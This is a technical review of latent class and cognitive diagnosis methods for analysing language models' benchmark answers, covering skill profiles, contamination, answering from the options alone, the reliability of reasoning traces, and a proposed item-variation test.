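A cognitive diagnosis model is a latent class model whose classes are patterns of skills. Each respondent either has or lacks each of K skills, which gives 2ᴷ possible classes. A table called the Q-matrix lists the skills that each item requires. In the DINA model, one of the simplest of this kind, respondents who have every skill that item j requires answer it correctly with probability c(j), and all other respondents do so with probability g(j).

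The table shows the four class profiles for a test of two skills, with c = 0.8 and g = 0.2 for every item.

| Skills | Algebra item | Geometry item | Item requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Algebra only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Geometry only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A plain latent class model with four classes would estimate twelve probabilities for these items, while the DINA model estimates six. The DINA model still assumes local independence within each class. Its restrictions also give each class a meaning in advance, if the Q-matrix is right.

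The closest work to a latent class analysis of benchmark answers is an application of this model, *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026). It fits the model, with 28 skills, to the results of 2,765 language models on 903 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The problems have no answer options, so the study concerns mathematical skills rather than ways of handling multiple choice.

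Twenty-eight skills allow about 268 million classes, almost all of which must be empty with 2,765 respondents. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated each language model's skills directly instead of summing over the classes:

1. A program grouped the problems by the meaning of their text and solutions, which gave 28 groups. Gemini 3 Pro summarised the skill that each group required.
2. This produced a first Q-matrix with one skill per problem.
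3. The estimation program alternated between guessing which skills each language model has and which skills each problem requires. It gave the first Q-matrix considerable weight but could overrule it.

For one problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve, the text had suggested only a skill with functions. The program added equation solving, which the solution does use.

On average, language models solved a problem about half the time when they had all the skills it required, and 15% of the time when they lacked at least one. Blind guessing would seldom succeed on problems that require a written answer, so the 15% more likely reflects errors in the Q-matrix, partial skills or another route to the solution. Other routes would be a problem for research on strategies, because the DINA model treats success by an unlisted route as a lucky guess.

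The classes are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested the program on simulated data that followed the DINA model exactly. In the setting most like the real data, with 3,000 respondents, 1,000 items and 30 skills, it got 98% of the individual skills right but got the complete skill pattern right for only 61% of respondents. Each class in this model is a complete pattern, so the program put about four in ten respondents in the wrong class, usually one that was nearly right.

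For the real data, Liu and colleagues mostly reported the probability that a language model has each skill, which they considered more stable than a yes-or-no classification. A language model's average probability across the 28 skills had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with its accuracy, so most of the new information is in the differences between skills. For example, DeepSeek's language models averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations.

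Comparisons between model families need more care. Variants of Llama 2 solved 28.5% of the problems, while variants of the later Llama 3 solved only 12.1%. Liu and colleagues had removed every language model with an accuracy below 5%, which may have left an unusually strong selection of Llama 2 variants.

### Skill scores for 3,811 language models

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced yes-or-no skills with a score from 0 to 1. It analysed 3,811 language models on 9,523 items from five benchmarks. Two of these, MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval, require written answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

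GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each item required, producing 13,276 descriptions. A program then merged similar descriptions into 100 skills. For each skill an item requires, the statistical model subtracts the item's difficulty from the language model's score. A small neural network turns these differences into a probability of success, and its design ensures that a higher score never lowers that probability.

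Three human annotators examined 780 of the links between items and skills, and at least two of the three accepted 83.6% of them. But 36 of the 100 skills had fewer than ten items, so a language model's score on any one of those skills is based on little evidence.

The scores were very stable when Arda and colleagues repeated the training from five random starts. For a typical skill, the language models' scores in two runs correlated at 0.96. The correlation was about zero for IRTNet, which describes each language model by several hundred unnamed abilities. It rose to between 0.10 and 0.43 after they rotated one run's abilities to match the other's. SKILLEVAL's scores are stable partly because every run uses the same Q-matrix, which fixes what each score refers to. Their stability therefore doesn't show that the 100 skills are the right ones, or that another list would give similar profiles.

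The predictions were less impressive. The table gives their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Statistical model | AUC, items seen in training | AUC, unseen items | Accuracy, unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 86.2% | Not possible | Not possible |
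| IRTNet, largest version | 81.7% | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| SKILLEVAL | 81.7% | 72.2% | 67.6% |

On items seen in training, a model with a single ability predicted answers better than SKILLEVAL did with 100 skills. The comparison is uneven because the one-ability model estimates each item's properties from the answers, whereas SKILLEVAL infers them from the item's text so that it can also handle new items. On new items, SKILLEVAL did somewhat worse than IRTNet, which lets every item depend on all the abilities. But SKILLEVAL was better at predicting a language model's overall score on an individual benchmark. For MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual scores on unseen items was 0.977 for SKILLEVAL and 0.852 for IRTNet.

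Far fewer dimensions can also give a readable description. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three continuous factors to 858 items from six benchmarks, and the factors remained stable across random splits of the data. Mathematics items from GSM8K dominated the first factor, everyday reasoning items from HellaSwag the second, and items about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA the third. GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks without answer options, so the first factor may partly reflect this difference in format.

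### Tests made for people

All these analyses estimate the structure from language models' own answers, which is safer than assuming that a structure found in people carries over. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared how people and three language models answered two established personality questionnaires. They found that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models, and suggested that the traits may not exist in them.

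Achievement tests can also work differently for people and chatbots. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave a 22-item chemistry test to 931 students and six chatbots, with 20 runs per chatbot. The average scores were similar, at about 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots. But the chatbots answered item 20 correctly every time, compared with 55% of students, and answered item 22 correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 66% of students.

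Logistic regression, one of the two methods used, flagged ten of the 22 items as unusually easy or hard for chatbots compared with students who did equally well on the rest of the test. Chatbots did relatively better on some items and students on others, so a latent class analysis of the combined answers might well separate the two groups. It might also divide the chatbots, because their scores had two peaks, one for the older versions and one for the newer, and a distribution of that shape can create a spurious class.

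The runs are not independent respondents either. Zeinfeld and colleagues gave each chatbot the whole test as one file and asked for a list of answers, so earlier answers could affect later ones. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of students, but this could not detect the effect of counting one chatbot 20 times.

### Classes or a continuum

Latent classes, maps and skill profiles can describe the same response matrix, but they make different claims about the respondents.

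| Description | What each language model receives | Differences it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Latent classes | Membership of one group | None within a group |
| Skill patterns | A yes or no for each skill | Only between patterns |
| Skill scores | A number for each skill | Any amount on each skill |
| Map | An overall level and a position | Any amount in level or position |

For Luo and colleagues' matrix, a two-dimensional map adds 14,218 coordinates to the Rasch model, about as many parameters as two and a half extra latent classes would add. Language models from two very different classes should form two clusters on this continuous map, so finding clusters is one way to look for classes.

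*Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) does this with answers on a five-point scale. On one factor it found three clusters, including one with an average answer of 4.3 and another with an average of 2.3. The study argues that the clusters are real because their answers differ so clearly, but cutting any continuous scale into high, middle and low would also produce groups with different answers. Clusters are convincing only if few respondents fall between them.

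Local independence gives a sharper test. Suppose that language models answer 250 yes-or-no items without regard to content, each with its own fixed probability of answering "Yes". The analyst randomly splits the items into two halves and records each model's share of "Yes" answers in each half. If there are two real classes, with probabilities of 25% and 75%, the two shares are unrelated within each class, because its members differ only by chance.

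If the chances are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the analyst splits the language models into two groups at 50%, the two shares still have a correlation of about 0.94 within each group, because the members still differ in the same way on both halves. With ten groups, the correlation in the middle ones is still about 0.3. An analyst who keeps adding classes to remove such correlations is probably dividing a continuum. The number of classes needed will then tend to grow with the amount of data, whereas it should settle if the classes are real.

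An analyst could also compare a mixture item response model with a map by hiding some of the answers in a matrix, fitting both to the rest and checking which predicts the hidden answers better. Both would have to allow for ability. Luo and colleagues' test with hidden answers would suit this purpose, but it did not include a class model, and neither did Fei and colleagues' test of their formula for the choice of distractor.

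Near-copies of a language model can pass all of these tests, because they form a tight cluster on a map and a class for them predicts their hidden answers very well. Evidence for discrete classes would therefore have to hold up when the analysis includes only one model per family, and when the hidden answers come from families that were not used to estimate the class profiles.

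## Do the classes correspond to strategies

Even a class that passes all these checks may not correspond to a single strategy, because different procedures can lead to the same answers. One person might add 348 and 274 from right to left, carrying digits. Another might add the hundreds, tens and units separately and then sum 500, 110 and 12. Both get 622, so they choose the same option.

If two strategies give every row of answers the same probability, more data from the same items would not show how many people use each one, or whether there are two strategies at all. To separate them, the analyst needs items on which they lead to different answers, and for accurate respondents this usually means different mistakes. In an addition problem, for example, the answer someone gets by forgetting to carry would be a useful distractor.

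### When a strategy can be recovered from outputs

The two ways of adding come from Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, who tried to recover strategies from written solutions instead of final answers. Their benchmark has six tasks, including addition, sorting and simple equations. Each task has three strategies that lead to the same correct answer. They trained small language models on a random mixture of these solutions and then looked for a hidden variable z that would separate the strategies. In its discrete form, their statistical model is

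P(y | x) = Σ r(z | x) × g(y | x, z)

Here x is the problem, y is the whole written solution, r(z | x) is the probability of each value of z given the problem, and g(y | x, z) is the probability of the solution given the problem and that value. The equation sums over the values of z, much as the latent class equation sums over classes.

The fit can be perfect even if z does not represent a strategy, because the original language model already gives each solution the right probability and g can ignore z. With the standard training method, the new model kept producing valid solutions, but z was a poor guide to the strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty got better results by giving more weight to the tokens that were hard for the original language model to predict, which tend to occur where one strategy departs from another. To test z, they took a value drawn for one problem, reused it on another and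 checked whether both solutions followed the same strategy.

Their theory of when this works assumes that the strategy is recognisable in the completed output, as it is in a solution that begins "300+200=500". A reply of "B" does not show the strategy, so the theory does not cover a response matrix that holds only letters or only right-or-wrong scores.

Classes found from full solutions can also fail to match strategies. If nothing penalises complexity, the method selects the grouping that carries the most information about the solution. Three equally common strategies carry about 1.6 bits, while four equally common ranges of solution length carry 2 bits, so the method would group solutions by length. The same value of z could also mean carrying on one problem and partial sums on the next. In a test of people, each person's row links their answers across items, which helps to prevent this,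 but independent answers from one language model have no such link.

### Eye movements during a test

Studies of people can look for evidence of a strategy in data other than the answers. On the balance scale task, response times cast doubt on Rule II even for children whose answers fitted it. Eye movements give more detail because they show which parts of an item a person read and for how long.

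In *Item Processing Patterns of Test-Takers in a Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Test*, Akbaş, Çorbacı and Kahraman (2026) tracked the eyes of 159 Turkish university students as they answered ten English items. They divided each item into up to ten areas, five for the instruction and lines of text and five for the options, and measured the time each student spent on each area. They then analysed each item separately using latent profile analysis, a version of latent class analysis for continuous measurements.

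The groups differed mainly in pace. Five items had a fast and a slow group, and the other five also had a moderate group. The fast group was right significantly more often than the slow group on six items. On item 1, for example, 78% of the fast group and 49% of the slow group answered correctly. On the other four items, the difference was not significant.

These groups are weak evidence of distinct strategies. On all ten items, BIC was still falling at four profiles, the largest number tried, as would be expected if reading pace varied continuously. The researchers chose two or three profiles partly for ease of interpretation. They also grouped students separately for each item, so a student could be fast on one and slow on the next.

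Apart from pace, the only difference was that the slow groups spent more time on the options than on the text, while the fast groups divided their time about evenly. Akbaş and colleagues suggest that slow readers may have searched the options by trial and error, but unfamiliar words could also have slowed them down. The researchers add that some fast students may have skipped text or guessed, and recommend think-aloud studies, in which people describe what they are doing as they work.

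To validate classes found in answers, an investigator would reverse the order of this analysis, first fitting the classes to the answers and then checking whether their members' eyes moved as the proposed strategies predict. For instance, members thought to work backwards from the options should look at the options early.

### Changing the item

A language model has no eye movements to record, but an evaluator can change an item and see whether the answer changes.

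| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Rotate the options | Whether the choice follows the content or the letter and position |
| Reassign only the labels | Whether the choice follows the label |
| Keep the key away from one letter | How much accuracy depends on that letter |
| Hide the options | How much the options help |
| Hide the question | Whether the options alone are enough to find the key |
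| Replace the distractors | Whether the key stands out only among its original distractors |
| Reword the item | Whether the answer depends on the exact wording |

In an early study of letter preference, *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) gave five small language models a prompt with no question and with the word "choice" in place of every option. All five favoured A. They then made four versions of MMLU, each with one letter that was never the correct answer, and took the lowest of the four accuracies as the score. A model that always answers A would score zero on the version where A is never correct. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 23.1% on the ordinary benchmark to 0.7% on that version, and Mistral's fell from 39.3% to 27.3%.

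The two Llama models in the study also favoured A when there was nothing to answer, but their accuracy on real items did not depend significantly on which letter was correct. A letter preference measured without content is therefore not necessarily the strategy a language model uses on a real item.

Hiding the options tests how much respondents depend on them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve language models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without the options. Without the options, accuracy fell by an average of 31.3 percentage points, with drops ranging from roughly 24 to 40 points. Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, and only for a respondent that knows nothing, so guessing alone cannot explain the average drop. The options may also have helped the models eliminate wrong answers or recognise a right answer that they could not produce. Stricter grading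 of open-ended replies could explain some of the drop too.

### Answering without the question

Accuracy with the question hidden seems to be the most direct evidence for a strategy based on cues in the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (October 2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger measured it for 12 language models from six families, using 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without reasoning first.

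All 12 language models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the question was shown, but in only 15 when it was hidden. Giving GPT-5 Mini more reasoning effort made its reasoning much longer but barely raised its accuracy when the question was hidden.

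To find out how the language models chose their answers, the researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 on ARC items with the question hidden, and they led to both right and wrong answers. One researcher identified five strategies, and a second independently labelled 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement.

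| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Noticing that one option is a well-known truth about living things |
| Eliminating options | Rejecting a food chain in which spiders eat grass |
| Finding patterns | Observing that three options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Deciding that the question must be about getting reliable results |
| Using shallow cues | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

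Only the last of these, the use of shallow cues, avoids the skills the item is supposed to test. It was also the least successful, since shallow cues in an ARC trace roughly halved the odds of a right answer. When the researchers repeated the analysis on MMLU, no strategy significantly predicted success or failure.

When a trace contained a guess at the missing question, the researchers checked whether it had the same meaning as the real one. The meanings matched in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures on ARC, and in 77% and 13% on MMLU. This suggests that reconstructing the question leads to the right answer. But a language model trained on the item could also have memorized the answer and reconstructed the question from it. No guess matched the original wording exactly, though Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the items had been in the training data.

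One item shows how to test for a single cue. The question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, reasoning in its trace that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini switched to the glass bottle. Because the replacement removed the cue but kept a correct answer among the options, the switch is stronger evidence that Gemini used the cue than the trace alone.

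### Memory as a rival explanation

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute models' success without the question mainly to contamination, meaning that benchmark items were in the training data. They tested 17 open-weight language models on six benchmarks. InternLM-2.5-7B chose the correct answer on 74.9% of HellaSwag items when it saw only the options, and on 89.2% when it also saw the question.

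They then tested three possible causes:

1. **Letter or position preference.** Shuffling the options hardly mattered. Average accuracy on ARC without the question went from 38.4% to 38.2%.
2. **Popular answers.** The researchers kept each key but took the distractors from other items. The accuracy of Qwen2-72B on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. This is still above chance, so some keys are attractive in themselves, but much of the success depended on the original set of options.
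3. **Contamination.** They trained Llama 2 on items from 15 MMLU subjects. Its accuracy without the question rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

The third experiment shows that memorising items can produce high accuracy without the question, but it does not show that this happened in the language models as released. Some of what Llama 2 learned carried over to subjects it had not trained on. The second experiment is ambiguous because taking distractors from other items removes clues to the missing question as well as the memorised set of options. A language model would therefore do worse whether it had memorised the items or inferred the questions.

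Earlier evidence conflicts with this. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models that saw only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, with no evidence of memorisation. Each explanation may be right for different items or language models, but measuring accuracy without the question cannot show which one applies.

A language model may be able to answer an item from the options alone and still use the question when it is there. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, reports that language models were much more accurate on items they could also solve from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on items that the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts. A class of items that are "solvable from the options" could therefore include both items with a giveaway cue and items on subjects in which the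 language model does well.

### How far to trust reasoning traces

A trace is the nearest equivalent to a person thinking aloud, but a language model may write a plausible explanation that did not produce its answer. Balepur and colleagues made three checks:

- Language models usually kept the same answer when they reasoned first, far more often than chance would predict.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the language model had chosen, with over 90% accuracy.
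- The researchers altered the options of 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the key or inserting "banana". The language models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

The first two are easy to pass. Agreement can be above chance even when many answers change, and an explanation invented to justify a choice would also reveal which option was chosen. The third is harder to pass, but the alterations were conspicuous. A language model might mention a banana listed among scientific purposes and still not mention that it prefers long options. The researchers treat traces only as "soft evidence".

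A cue that appears in a trace may also not have affected the answer. In traces written with the question present, shallow cues usually appeared as a final check, after the language model had solved the item. Some answers will have no useful trace, because language models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

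Traces are therefore most useful for suggesting a strategy that an evaluator can then test by changing the item, as the researchers did with the car engine.

### A proposed test

Latent class analysis could combine several of these changes. The design below is this report's own proposal, and no published study appears to have used it. It uses data from one language model. Each row is an item and each column is a version of that item, so the classes are groups of items.

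The evaluator first finds the language model's favourite letter, for example with Moore and colleagues' empty prompt. If it is A, the test uses only items whose key is at B, C or D, and the rotated version of each item moves the key to A. The reworded version changes the wording of the question and options but keeps their meaning, order and relative length. Each answer comes from a separate call with its own random seed, and the evaluator records whether it is correct.

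The table gives illustrative probabilities of choosing the key among four options.

| Basis of the answer | Original | Rotated | Options only | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Cue in the options | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Letter A | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Memorised wording | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Hiding the question affects only the content profile, moving the key affects only the letter profile, and rewording affects only the memorised profile. The memorised profile assumes that the language model remembers the text of the key and can recognise an item from its options. If the model remembered only the letter, moving the key would also make it fail.

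Four right-or-wrong columns are too few to estimate these four classes, because the classes need 19 parameters and the columns supply only 15 independent numbers. Combining the three changes in every possible way gives eight columns. One version, for example, is rotated and reworded and has its question hidden. Eight columns are enough to identify up to eight classes under Allman and colleagues' condition. A fifth class can then be added, with probabilities of about 0.25 throughout, for items on which the language model guesses evenly.

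Each item now provides substantial evidence. Suppose the language model answers all four versions with the original wording correctly and all four reworded versions incorrectly. Each wrong answer has a probability of 0.75 under the memorised profile and 0.15 under the option-cue profile, so the four wrong answers together favour the memorised profile by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. This ratio assumes local independence, which will hold only roughly because items in a class differ in difficulty. Some classes may therefore be only stronger or weaker versions of the same profile.

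The option-cue profile remains ambiguous, because a language model could also have it if it worked from the question whenever the question was present and used a cue only when the question was hidden. To separate these cases, the evaluator keeps the options and asks a new, easy question with a different correct answer. For the exothermic item, the new question could be "Which of these keeps food cold?" A language model that works from the question will now choose the refrigerator, while one that looks for the odd one out will still choose the car engine.

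The evaluator should leave these new questions out of the analysis that finds the classes. If the language model switches to the new answer as often on items in the option-cue class as on items in the content class, it was using the question for both, and the interpretation of the option-cue class as a cue strategy is wrong. The memorised class needs a different check, using items written after the language model's training ended. If a class with the same profile is just as common among those items, memory cannot explain it, and the rewording probably made the items harder.
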